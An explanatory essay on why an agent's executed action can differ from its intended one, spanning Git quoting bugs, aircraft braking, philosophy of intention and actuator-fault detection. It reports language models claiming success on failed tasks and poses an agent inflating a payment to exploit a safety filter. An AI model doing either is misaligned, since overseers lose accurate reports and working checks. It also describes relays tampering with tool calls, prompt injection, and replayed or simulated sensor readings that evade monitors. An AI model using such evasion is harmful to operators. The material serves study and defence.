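# When an agent's executed action differs from its intended action

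## The path from a decision to its effect

An agent's executed action differs from its intended action when something between the decision and its effect changes the command. The agent may be a robot arm, an aircraft's braking computer or a language model that writes and runs software. The cause may be a worn motor, a lost quotation mark, a safety filter or an attacker. Control engineers, machine-learning researchers and security researchers have each studied part of the problem, mostly under different names.

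A language model working as a programmer has changed some code and is recording the change in Git, the program that keeps the project's history. Each entry in that history, called a commit, has a short message, and the model chooses `rename "id" to "key"`. It writes a correct command, which runs on a Windows computer under PowerShell 5.1, the command interpreter that comes with Windows. Git receives the message without its quotation marks, as `rename id to key`, and records the commit with that message without reporting an error.

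The quotation marks disappear because two programs parse the command in turn. PowerShell splits the command into arguments and then, as Microsoft's *about_Parsing* documents, joins them into a single string for the program it starts. Version 5.1 does not escape quotation marks inside the message when it builds that string. The receiving program splits the string again, treats those marks as grouping words together, and discards them. PowerShell 7.3 changed this behaviour to preserve the marks.

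In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models a commit task of this kind and ran each model three times. Every model wrote a correct command, but only one of the 39 runs produced the intended message, and 19 runs ended with a report of success even though the task had failed.

### Issued action, executed action, effect

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, the policy is written as π(a | s), the probability that the agent picks action a in state s. A language model also has a policy, since it assigns probabilities to possible continuations of the text it is given. To act on anything outside that text, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a program or service and gives the arguments. A harness, ordinary software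 around the model, reads the call, carries it out and returns the result to the model as new text.

The issued action is the command the agent sends. The executed action is the command the receiving system carries out, after any changes along the way. The effect is the change in the world that the executed action produces. In the Git case, the issued action contains the quotation marks, the executed action lacks them, and the effect is a commit with the wrong message. People disagree about whether to call the issued action "intended", but a log can at least record it.

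The execution path is everything between the issued action and its effect, and each hand-over from one component to the next is a hop. A divergence is a difference between the issued and the executed action. Yang and colleagues formalize this. Let a be the action that the agent's call denotes, and let rᵢ be the action that the receiver at hop i reads from its input. The path is faithful if rᵢ = a at every hop. Otherwise, the first divergence is at the smallest i for which rᵢ ≠ a. They compare actions rather than strings because a shell can interpret two differently written commands as the same action.

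*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) represents the whole path from decision to executed action with a single function. The standard model of reinforcement learning assumes that the environment receives exactly the action that the policy picks. The paper adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. If P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s) everywhere, nothing interferes. Otherwise, the agent's "virtual" policy, which it has learned, differs from its "empirical" policy, which an onlooker would infer from the actions that take place. The function is enough for studying how an agent learns under interference, but it doesn't show where on the path the interference occurs.

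A divergence is silent if the agent gets no error and loud if it does. The loss of the quotation marks is silent. Cutting off the second half of a command is usually loud, because the shell cannot parse what remains. Exit codes, the numbers programs return to indicate success or failure, are a poor guide to whether a divergence occurred. In *QuoteBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran shell commands written by language models and then inspected the files. Between 23 and 47 percent of the failed runs, counting failures from any cause, returned the code for success.

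### The path in a robot and in a language-model agent

For a robot the path is a loop:

controller → driver → actuator → body → sensor → controller

The controller computes a command, such as to turn an elbow joint by ten degrees. The driver, a power electronics circuit, converts the command into a current, and the actuator, here a motor, converts the current into motion. The body moves and makes contact with anything in its way. A sensor measures the result, and the controller uses the measurement to compute its next command.

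Nancy Leveson and John Thomas trace this loop in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), a guide to a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Their running example is a computer that applies an aircraft's brakes after landing. A wiring error can stop the Brake command from reaching the actuator. If the command does arrive, the actuator may have failed, or may respond so slowly that the aircraft brakes too little. Even if the actuator responds properly, there may be too little hydraulic pressure for the brakes to work. An action can also be executed without being issued, as when a hydraulic valve fails and applies the brakes during take-off.

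On a wet runway, an aircraft's brakes may engage correctly while its wheels slide over the water. The aircraft does not slow down, but this is not a divergence, because the executed action matches the issued one and only the effect is missing. From the cockpit, this may look much like a failed actuator.

For a language-model agent the path runs:

model → provider → relay → harness → shell → program

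The provider is the company whose servers run the model. The relay, also known as an API router, is a third-party service between the provider and the harness. Many set-ups don't have one. Developers use relays to manage access keys and to switch between models without changing their own software. The shell is the command interpreter (PowerShell in the Git case), and the program is whatever the command starts. The program's output then goes back to the model as part of the text it uses to pick its next action.

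| Where on the path | How a change can enter |
|---|---|
| Provider to harness, through a relay | The relay rewrites the tool call or adds another one |
| Inside the harness | A safety rule blocks or edits the call |
| Harness to shell | The harness wraps the command in further text, and the launch cuts it short or merges pairs of backslashes |
| Shell to program | Quotation marks vanish, or one argument becomes several |
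| Inside the program | A batch file replaces the literal text `%PATH%` with a list of folders |

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a relay ends the encrypted connection from the harness and opens a separate one to the provider. Inside the relay, the whole exchange, including tool calls, is plain text that the relay can read and alter. The harness cannot detect whether the relay has returned the provider's exact response or a substitute.

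Yang and colleagues count five hops from the harness to the program's own parsing of its arguments. A relay before the harness adds to those five. The path can also be longer at the other end, because a command for a remote machine or a software container often passes through a second shell, which parses the text again by its own rules.

### Four kinds of cause

We can classify the causes of divergence by whether anyone meant to change the action and whether the people in charge of the system had authorised the change, or at least accepted it in advance.

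| | Authorised or accepted | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate** | Override | Tampering |
| **Not deliberate** | Random noise | Fault |

Random noise and faults are both accidental, but a fault is a deviation too large to tolerate. IFAC's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control, defines a fault as an "unpermitted deviation" of some property of a system from its acceptable or usual condition. If a motor commanded to turn 10 degrees turns 10.1, the error is noise that its designers will have allowed for, but if it stops at 4 degrees, it has a fault.

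An override is a deliberate change made by someone with the authority to make it. A safety driver who steers a self-driving car back onto the road overrides the car's steering command. Software actions can also be overridden. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a hook, which is code supplied by the developer that runs before a tool call and can block or modify it. The documentation gives the example of a rule against dangerous shell commands.

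Tampering is also deliberate, but nobody with authority has agreed to it. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 relays and found nine that inserted malicious code into the responses they carried. The developers who used such relays had permitted them to read and forward traffic, but not to rewrite it.

Leveson and Thomas describe two scenarios that show how little the classification of a failure depends on its mechanism. In the first, the braking computer sends its Brake command and nothing happens, because an earlier command had put the wheel brakes into an alternate mode that bypasses the computer. The second is the same, except that an attacker injected the earlier command. The first case is an override if the crew chose the alternate mode, while the second is tampering. The braking computer could not distinguish the two cases by the behaviour of the brakes.

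Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, write the executed action as ã = ν(π(s)), where π(s) is the policy's choice and ν is whatever disturbs it. The same ν can stand for a noisy actuator, a weak one or a broken one, and researchers commonly model all of these as an adversary who picks the worst disturbance. An agent that only has to cope with the disturbance may not need to know its cause, but someone repairing the system or assigning blame does.

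Some cases don't fit neatly into the table. Losing a quotation mark is normal behavior for PowerShell 5.1, so PowerShell itself has no fault by IFAC's definition. The accident happens because the command was written for one set of rules and the path applies another. The table can include such accidents only if "fault" covers them too. Exploration noise is also hard to classify. Learning algorithms often add random changes to an agent's actions so that it tries things it otherwise wouldn't. Someone added the randomness on purpose, but nobody chose the individual changes.

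### Bad decisions and injected instructions

When an agent issues the wrong command and the path delivers it exactly, no divergence has occurred. The fault arose before the agent issued the command, perhaps because it misread the situation or someone persuaded it to make a bad choice.

Leveson and Thomas build this boundary into their method by searching separately for reasons a controller would send an unsafe command and reasons a command would go wrong on its way or fail to take effect. In one scenario of the first kind, the wheel-speed signal briefly drops to zero while the anti-skid system is working, so the braking computer registers the aircraft as stationary and sends no Brake command. The aircraft rolls on, just as it would with a failed actuator, but no command was altered because none was sent. Yang and colleagues apply the same rule to language models. If the text of a call is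 wrong for the shell that receives it, they treat the failure as a generation error, because the path executed a mistaken intent as written.

Prompt injection is another cause of bad decisions. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and when the model reads them, they influence what it decides to produce. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a malicious relay, which changes a response that may have been harmless when the provider sent it. An attacker could obtain the same shell command by either route, but the defences differ. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages protects it against injection from those pages, but not against a relay that edits the call after the model has written it.

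Because a relay carries traffic in both directions, it can corrupt the model's decision by altering a file's contents on the way to the model, or make the executed action differ from the intended one by altering the tool call on the way back. Security papers can obscure this distinction because they often use "agent" to mean the program on the user's computer, which receives the altered tool call as an input. If we treat the model as the part that decides, the tool call is altered after the decision.

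### Checking, responsibility and blame

If an agent's commands always arrived intact, it could treat its decisions as a record of what it had done. Otherwise, it has to decide whether to check what happened. Leveson and Thomas describe a common design flaw in which a controller assumes that its earlier commands worked. In their example, the braking computer doesn't send a Brake command because it assumes an earlier one is already slowing the aircraft. In the Git case, checking would be easy because Git normally prints the first line of the stored message, which shows that the marks are missing. In other cases, checking takes time or money, and the result may come back through the same relay that changed the command.

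It can also be unclear who is responsible for the result. In the Git case, the model wrote a correct command, the harness developer chose to launch it through PowerShell 5.1, Microsoft wrote that shell, and the user relied on a report of success. An override also involves a supervisor, who deliberately changed the action and had the authority to do so, but may have chosen badly.

An observer has to work backwards from the outcome. A colleague who finds `rename id to key` in the project's history will probably suppose that the model left the marks out. The usual log of a run is of limited help because it records the call the agent sent and the result that came back, but not what each hop received in between. From that record, the observer has to tell whether the agent chose badly or something altered a sound command on its way.

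## What counts as the intended action

To say that something altered an action, we need an intended action to compare with the executed one. The four candidates are the command the agent issued, the plan in its reasoning, the outcome it was aiming for, and what the user wanted. These usually agree, and then it doesn't matter which one we use.

Suppose an office manager asks a language-model agent to pay the caterer. The manager agreed a price of £60 by phone, but the agent finds only an emailed invoice for £50, so it aims to pay the caterer exactly £50. In its reasoning, it writes that it will transfer £50 to the account ending in 21, a number it took from an old invoice. The caterer has since closed that account. But the tool call the agent writes is for £500. A relay then replaces the account number, and the bank sends £500 to a thief's account ending in 99.

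| Candidate | Its content here | What went wrong by this measure |
|---|---|---|
| Issued command | Transfer £500 to account 21 | The account number changed |
| Plan | Transfer £50 to account 21 | The account number and the amount changed |
| Aimed outcome | The caterer has £50 | The caterer has nothing |
| User's wish | The caterer has £60 | The caterer has nothing, and the plan would have fallen £10 short anyway |

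Without the relay, the executed action would have matched the issued command, and the caterer would still have received no money.

### Mistakes in performance and mistakes in judgement

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, describes a shopper who fills a basket from a shopping list while a detective follows and writes down what goes into it. If the shopper's list has butter on it but the basket contains margarine, the shopper has made what Anscombe calls a mistake in performance and should change the basket. If the detective's list has butter on it instead of margarine, the detective has made a mistake in judgement and should change the list. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit" (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

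A language-model agent writes both kinds of list. Its tool call is like the shopping list, and its final report is like the detective's. In the Git case, the commit lacked the quotation marks that the command contained, so the right repair is to change the commit. The models that reported success made a mistake in judgement, which is repaired by changing the report. Unlike the shopper, who does the shopping in person, an agent relies on every step of the execution path to carry out its action, so a mistake in performance need not be the agent's own.

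An agent can do exactly what it intended and still fail because the intention was wrong. If a household needs milk and the shopping list omits it, a shopper who buys everything on the list still comes home without milk. Psychologists who study human error have separate names for this failure and for failing to carry out an intention. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as the performance of an action that was not what the person intended. It examines about 1,000 incidents, including one in which a person meant to toss a dirty shirt into the laundry basket and threw it into the toilet. The analysis leaves out errors in choosing goals and making decisions.

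James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, sorts errors with three questions. Did the person have a prior intention to act? If not, the act was involuntary. Did the actions go as planned? If not, the person made a slip, or a lapse if memory failed. Did the actions achieve the desired outcome? If they went as planned but didn't achieve it, the person probably made a mistake, meaning the plan was inadequate. A doctor who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip, and one who uses the wrong formula to calculate a dose has made a mistake. *Slips, Thoughts and Actions* (Felix 2015) combines the psychologists' term with Anscombe's by describing slips as errors in performance in which an agent violates its own governing intention.

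In the payment example, writing £500 for £50 is a slip, and relying on an old invoice for the account number is a mistake. The relay's change is neither, because both terms describe errors that people make themselves. "Slip" is therefore useful for describing errors that arise between the plan and the issued command, which comparing issued and executed actions would miss.

### Intentional under a description

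Donald Davidson, whose work is the starting point for most causal theories of action, held that an action is intentional only under some descriptions. In his example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry, a person flips a switch, turns on the light and alerts a burglar. These are three descriptions of one action, which is intentional under the first two but not the third. Davidson concluded that all we ever do is move our bodies, and that the rest is "up to nature".

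By the same reasoning, an agent only ever issues commands, and the execution path determines the rest. The agent in the example wrote a tool call, transferred money and paid a thief, all in one act. On Davidson's view, it paid the thief, but not intentionally.

Anscombe finds the descriptions under which an action is intentional by asking "Why?" In her example, a man moves his arms up and down to operate a pump, operates the pump to supply a house with water, and supplies the water to poison the people who live there. If he answers that he wasn't aware he was doing one of these things, his action wasn't intentional under that description. Similarly, the payment agent wrote its call in order to transfer £50 to account 21, and it intended that transfer to get £50 to the caterer. The command, the plan and the aim are links in one chain of reasons, so they don't really conflict. The £500 isn't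 part of the chain, because the agent has no answer to why it wrote that amount. Nor is the manager's £60, because the agent never knew about it.

An action doesn't count as the intended one just because an intention caused the right result. Davidson imagines a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hold loosens. His want and belief caused the movement they would justify, but he did not let go intentionally. In another of Davidson's cases, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man fired intentionally, but the death came about in a way he hadn't planned.

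Philosophers have proposed many conditions to exclude such cases. One is that the movement must respond to circumstances. The climber's hands fail this condition because they would not have adjusted if the rope had turned out to be sticky. Another is that a consequence must come about roughly according to the agent's plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no proposal is generally accepted. The plan condition is easier to apply to software because the plan is often written down.

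### Intention as a reason that a guarantee would remove

Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to calculate it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from an agent's beliefs and preferences. The beliefs are probabilities over the ways the world might work, and the preferences are utilities, numbers that rate how good each outcome is. They give three definitions:

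- An agent intended the action *a* if it did *a*, had at least one alternative, and expected *a* to be at least as good as every alternative.
- It intended to affect some variables *O* by doing *a* if, once we fix *O* at the values that *a* would give them, some alternative becomes at least as good as *a*. *O* may be part of a larger set *O′* for which this holds, provided that no smaller part of *O′* would do.
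- It intended to bring about a particular value *o* if it intended to affect *O*, thought *o* possible, and rated *o* at least as highly as any other value it thought possible.

The main condition in the definition of intending to affect something is

E[u(a)] ≤ max over a′ of E[u(a′, with O′ fixed as it would be under a)]

where E is the expected value, u is the utility, and a′ ranges over a "reference set" of alternatives that the modeller chooses.

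In a simpler version of the payment, the agent has the right account number and is deciding whether to send £50. It believes there is a 1 percent chance that the relay will redirect the money to a thief. It assigns a value of 10 to the caterer being paid, −1 to sending the money, and 0 to whatever the thief gets. Sending is worth 0.99 × 10 − 1 = 8.9, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the caterer were guaranteed to be paid in exactly the cases where sending would have worked, even if the agent did nothing, then doing nothing would be worth 9.9 and the agent would have no reason to send. The agent therefore intended to affect whether the caterer gets paid, and the result it intended was that the caterer is paid. If we instead hold fixed what the thief receives, doing nothing is still worth 0, and the agent would still send the money. So if the relay redirects the payment, the agent has helped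 to cause the thief's gain without intending it.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea. In its simplest definition, an agent that takes action *a* intends to cause an outcome *o* of that action if it would have done just as well by choosing some alternative *a′*, had *a′* also been certain to produce *o*. The full definition also specifies the "settings", the ways chance might turn out, in which the guarantee applies, and it excludes any setting that isn't needed. In the payment example, the relay is honest in one setting and dishonest in the other. Guaranteeing payment in the honest setting is enough to make doing nothing worth 9.9. The definition excludes the dishonest setting because sending would not have paid the caterer there, so there is nothing useful to guarantee. The agent therefore intentionally pays the caterer if the relay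 is honest, but does not intentionally cause the theft if the relay is dishonest.

The settings matter because an agent's favourite outcome may be outside its control. Ward and colleagues describe an algorithm that recommends videos and earns its highest reward when a viewer falls asleep with the app running. Nothing the algorithm recommends can put the viewer to sleep, yet it intends this outcome under the earlier definition, though not under Ward and colleagues' definition.

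The results still depend on choices by whoever builds the model. In one example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and will impress his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but if the alternative is another job at the same pay, he intends only to impress her.

Both accounts also treat foreseen side-effects as unintended. Ward and colleagues give the case of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. Bob would start the fire whether or not it destroyed the car, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. In ordinary usage, however, a person can cause a harm intentionally without intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) entry has a variant of Anscombe's pump in which a man takes money to pump water, discovers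 that the water is poisoned, and carries on. He poisons the household intentionally, even though he doesn't intend the harm. An agent that knew its relay was stealing payments and kept using it would be in much the same position.

### Four hard cases

Each case below starts from a plan to pay the caterer's £50 invoice and changes one thing.

| Case | Executed action matches the issued command | Executed action matches the plan | Aim achieved |
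|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling picks "500" instead of "50" | Yes | No | No |
| A fault turns a closed account's number into the right one | No | No | Yes |
| The receiving program reads the command by other rules | Yes, as text | No | No |
| A filter cuts £500 to £50, as the agent expected | No | Yes | Yes |

**An unlikely number.** Sampling draws each piece of a language model's text at random, according to the model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives "50" a probability of 98 percent and "500" a probability of 2 percent, and the draw produces "500". The call contains £500 and the bank sends £500, so the path is faithful. The result is the same under Langlois and Everitt's function, because £500 payments occur exactly as often as the policy produces them.

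The formal definitions instead imply that the overpayment was unintended. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent that expects paying £500 to be worse than paying £50 did not intend to send £500. They handle Davidson's climber differently, arguing that he had no alternatives left when he let go. That argument would fit the model too, since it cannot influence the draw once it has produced its probabilities. Ward and colleagues treat randomness as a private seed that the policy takes as an input, so the agent chooses a whole policy, and the occasional overpayment is not part of its reason for choosing that policy.

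Paying £500 is therefore a slip, much like the tenfold error on the prescription. But the 98 percent doesn't establish this on its own, because a model can give 98 percent to an amount the agent doesn't intend to pay. If the invoice had been for £500 and the agent had planned to pay that, the unlikely amount would have been the intended one. If the model had split its probability 55 to 45 and had no plan, there might be no fact about which amount it intended.

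We define the issued action as the command the agent sends, so sampling happens inside the agent. If we instead counted sampling as the first hop on the path, the slip would be a divergence.

**A lucky fault.** The agent sends £50 to the closed account, but a fault in transit happens to change the account number to the caterer's new one. As in the stampede case, the agent gets what it aimed at by a route outside its plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more everyday version, in which someone intends to skip breakfast and then skips it by forgetting about it. The person fulfills the intention but doesn't skip breakfast intentionally.

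Ward and colleagues' definition excludes only some lucky outcomes from what an agent intentionally causes. In one of their examples, a spy sends signals to lead submarines into a minefield. If a signal is lost and the submarine wanders into the minefield by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause this, because it would have happened whatever the spy did. Likewise, an agent does not intentionally pay the caterer if its payment disappears and someone else pays. With the altered account number, however, no money would have moved without the agent's command. A guarantee that the caterer would be paid would still have removed the agent's reason to send the money, so the payment passes their simplest test. That test doesn't compare the actual route with the planned one, which matters to an engineer because the same fault could send the next payment to the wrong account.

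Norman describes a text editor with one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. A user who wanted to insert the word "edit" into a manuscript typed it while the editor was in command mode. The editor received every letter as typed but treated the letters as commands, which destroyed the whole manuscript. Norman classes this as a slip because the user had misjudged which mode the editor was in. Reason's scheme could class it as a mistake instead, because it counts misapplying a normally good rule as a mistake.

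The same question arises when an agent writes a command for one shell and a different shell runs it. If the issued action is the text of the command, the executed action matches it. If the issued action is what the text means, the answer depends on which shell's rules determine the meaning. Yang and colleagues use the receiving shell's rules, so the failure counts as the model's error. That seems right if the agent could have known which shell would receive the command, but harsh if the harness gave it no way to find out.

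Suppose a safety filter reduces every transfer above £50 to £50, and the agent knows this. To send £50, it issues a transfer of £500. A monitor that compares the issued and executed actions will report an override, even though the agent sent the amount it intended. If someone has switched the filter off, the recipient will get £500 and the monitor will report nothing.

The formal definitions handle this case well, because under them an action's value depends on the agent's beliefs about what happens to it. This agent believes that issuing £500 is a way of paying £50. Less comfortably, an agent that issues a destructive command, certain that a filter will block it, does not intend the destruction under either account, because it doesn't believe the command can cause any. We might still blame it for relying on the filter.

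### Whether software can intend anything

Some researchers object to all talk of intention in software. Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan, who warns against applying words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends" to AI systems. Others avoid the word by writing that a system acts as if it were pursuing an incentive, or by defining lying for language models without mentioning an intention to deceive.

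Ward and colleagues reply with a definition that an observer can test through behaviour alone. The observer guarantees an outcome in advance and checks whether the system then acts differently. They tried this on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the message added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By their definition, this is evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek help. To test the payment agent, we could tell it that the caterer already has the £50 and see whether it still sends the money.

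The test can be misleading. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. In either case, adding the sentence changed more than the outcome. The definition is also very broad, as they acknowledge. For example, a thermostat that stops heating once the room is warm would satisfy it.

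Such a thin notion is enough for comparing actions. We can judge whether the heating works by the thermostat's set temperature without settling whether the thermostat wants anything. The objection has more force against Anscombe's account, in which acting intentionally requires knowing what one is doing, and against any attempt to hold the software itself morally guilty.

### Which measure to use

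For engineering, the issued command is the best choice, and it is the usual convention in tests of tool calls. A log can record the command before anything changes it, and two engineers can compare it with the executed action without agreeing on what the agent believed. This comparison misses the slip that turned £50 into £500, and it raises a false alarm when an agent was counting on a filter. To catch slips, an engineer also has to compare the command with the plan.

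Blame depends more on the plan and the intended outcome. An agent that wrote £500 through a slip and one that meant to overpay issue the same command and differ only in their plans and aims. These are harder to establish, because an agent may write no plan or an incomplete one, and Ward and colleagues note that it is difficult to examine the beliefs of a real AI system. An agent with good aims can also be careless, as the payment agent was when it took an account number from an old invoice without checking it. How much blame that deserves is a separate question.

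What the user wanted is the natural standard for judging whether the agent was useful, but it is a poor measure of execution because every misunderstanding between the user and the agent also counts as a failure. An agent that paid the £50 invoice without error would fail by this measure if the user wanted something else because of a phone call the agent had no record of.

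## Actuator faults: finding them and planning for them

A motor command is a number, such as a torque, a speed or a joint angle, so engineers can write a fault as a formula that turns the issued action into the executed one. They can use the formula to predict how the fault would affect sensor readings, and a planner can use it to choose actions that allow for the fault.

### Common faults as formulas

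Let u_cmd be the issued command and u_exec the executed one. A healthy actuator gives u_exec = u_cmd. A standard model of a damaged one is

u_exec = (1 − λ)u_cmd + b

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the loss of effectiveness and b is the bias, a constant error that doesn't depend on the command. A motor with λ = 0.4 and no bias delivers 60 percent of every command. Other faults need their own formulas.

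| Fault | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of effectiveness | u_exec = (1 − λ)u_cmd | A worn motor produces too little torque |
| Bias | u_exec = u_cmd + b | The steering pulls two degrees to the left |
| Stuck actuator | u_exec = c | A valve jams half open |
| Saturation | u_exec = u_cmd, cut off at u_min and u_max | A motor reaches its maximum torque |
| Delay | u_exec(t) = u_cmd(t − d) | Commands arrive d steps late |
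| Dropout | u_exec(t) = u_cmd(t) with probability 1 − p, otherwise u_exec(t − 1) | A loose cable loses some commands, and the actuator repeats the last one |

Saturation isn't always a fault, since every actuator has limits and its designers know them. It becomes a fault when the limits shrink.

The right formula depends on whether the command specifies a torque or a joint angle. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a locked joint, which cannot move, from a joint whose motor has lost power, which swings freely under gravity. If the command is a torque, λ = 1 represents a complete loss of power. If the command is a joint angle, λ = 1 would instead mean that the joint goes to angle zero and holds it there.

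The harm a fault does also depends on where it occurs. In *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot hand with 16 joints turns a cube in its fingers. A controller trained without faults succeeded 97 percent of the time when no joint was faulty. A biased command to a joint in the index finger lowered its success rate by 52 percentage points, and a reduced range of motion there lowered it by 37. Several other combinations of fault and finger lowered it much less.

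### Detecting a fault from the residual

A controller usually cannot observe u_exec, so it measures the effect of a command and compares it with the effect that a model predicts. The difference between the two is called the residual. The human brain seems to make a similar comparison for the body's own movements.

Suppose a wheeled robot issues a command that should add 1.0 m/s to its speed. The measured gain is 0.6 m/s, with random measurement errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. The residual is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4 m/s, or four standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, noise alone would produce a residual this large about once in 16,000 measurements.

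Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025), in *DynaMark*, give the usual form of this test for several sensor readings at once. If r is the list of residuals and Q is the covariance matrix of the noise, the detector computes

g = rᵀQ⁻¹r

and raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold. In a healthy system with n readings, g follows a chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom, which determines how often a given threshold causes false alarms. For the robot, n = 1 and g = (−0.4/0.1)² = 16. A threshold of 6.63 would give a false alarm in 1 percent of checks.

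A one percent false alarm rate is too high for a controller that runs the check 50 times a second, because it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. The designer can raise the threshold, but the detector will then miss small faults. Another option is to accumulate evidence over many checks. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector that keeps a running sum of residuals and shrinks it by a fixed amount at each check. Random errors mostly cancel, while a small but persistent deviation builds up until it crosses the threshold.

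### Telling one cause from another

A large residual shows that the model's prediction was wrong, but not why. The robot's missing 0.4 m/s would be explained equally well by a motor that has lost 40 percent of its effectiveness or by an uphill slope that slows the robot by 0.4 m/s. The weak motor is a divergence, but the slope, like the wet runway in the braking example, is not.

The robot can tell these two explanations apart by issuing a command of zero. On the slope it still loses 0.4 m/s, but with a weak motor on level ground its speed doesn't change. Testing other explanations requires other commands, as this table of expected speed gains in m/s shows.

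| Cause | Command 1.0 | Command 0.5 | Command 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak motor, λ = 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Uphill slope | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Motor saturates at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Motor stuck at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A half-strength command distinguishes a weak motor from a saturated one, which a zero command can't do. The expected gains under the half-strength command differ by only 0.2 m/s, or two standard deviations, so the robot should repeat the test, since averaging four measurements halves the noise.

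A bias of b = −0.4 gives the same gains as the slope for every command in the table. The robot has to turn round to tell them apart, because the slope then adds 0.4 m/s while the bias still subtracts it.

Diagnosis may therefore require trying a different action. The robot could repeat its original command a thousand times and measure the shortfall precisely without learning its cause. A test can also be dangerous. For example, an aircraft that needs its brakes after landing cannot release them to find out whether they are weak. In some cases an extra sensor could replace the test, such as a tilt sensor to measure the slope.

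### When the sensor readings are false

Residuals are only as trustworthy as the measurements used to compute them. In 2010, the computer worm Stuxnet took over computers that controlled centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment facility. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) recounts how the worm commanded the centrifuges to spin so fast that they tore themselves apart. Before each attack, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings. During the attack, it played them in a loop to the alarm software and the control room, so the tampering set off no alarm.

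An attacker who controls a sensor can do better than replaying a recording. Suppose the machine's state x, such as its speed, changes according to

x(t + 1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t + 1)

where u is the command, w is a random disturbance with variance σ_w², and a and b are known constants. (Here b measures how strongly a command acts and is not a bias.) If the attacker also knows the rule that turns readings into commands, they can work out which command each false reading will trigger. They can then simulate a healthy machine, adding made-up disturbances with the same variance as the real ones, and report the simulated readings. The residuals will look exactly like those of a healthy machine, so no statistical test of them can reveal the attack.

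The defence is to make the commands unpredictable. At each step, the actuator adds a small, secret random number e(t), with variance σ_e², to the command that the control rule specifies. The distribution of these numbers can be public. Engineers call this physical watermarking. True readings contain the machine's response to the secret numbers, while readings that an attacker recorded or simulated do not.

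Satchidanandan and Kumar propose two tests. The actuator computes the residual once with the watermark in its prediction and once without it. Over a long run, the average squared residual should be σ_w² in the first test and σ_w² + b²σ_e² in the second. The next table gives these averages for b = 1 and σ_w² = σ_e² = 0.01.

| What the sensor reports | Watermark included (should be 0.01) | Watermark left out (should be 0.02) |
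|---|---|---|
| The true state | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A simulation with normal disturbances | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| A simulation with disturbances of twice the variance | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| A simulation with no disturbances | 0.01 | 0 |

Each of the last two simulations passes one test and fails the other, so the actuator needs both tests. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that if false readings pass both tests indefinitely, the average squared distortion the attacker has added is zero. This holds even if the attacker sees the true state, because they still cannot separate the watermark from the ordinary disturbances.

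The watermark worsens control because the machine now responds to deliberate noise as well as to disturbances. In the formula for how far the state strays from its target, the watermark adds b²σ_e² to the variance of the disturbances. With the numbers in the table, this doubles the variance of the state. A weaker watermark worsens control less but takes longer to expose an attack. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) describes applying the watermark only some of the time, which also saves effort.

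Aftabi and colleagues instead train a policy that varies the watermark's strength, keeping it weak in normal operation and strengthening it when the detector's confidence in an attack rises. In tests on an emulated machine-tool controller, a simulated mass on a spring and a real stepper motor, the policy detected replayed readings faster than fixed watermarks did and disturbed the control less. Parameshwaran and colleagues extend the method to a simulated robot arm that a camera guides around a person's moving arm. A neural network predicts how the camera images should change in response to the watermarked command. If the evidence of a replay persists, a supervisor uses the robot arm's joint sensors to bring it to a smooth stop.

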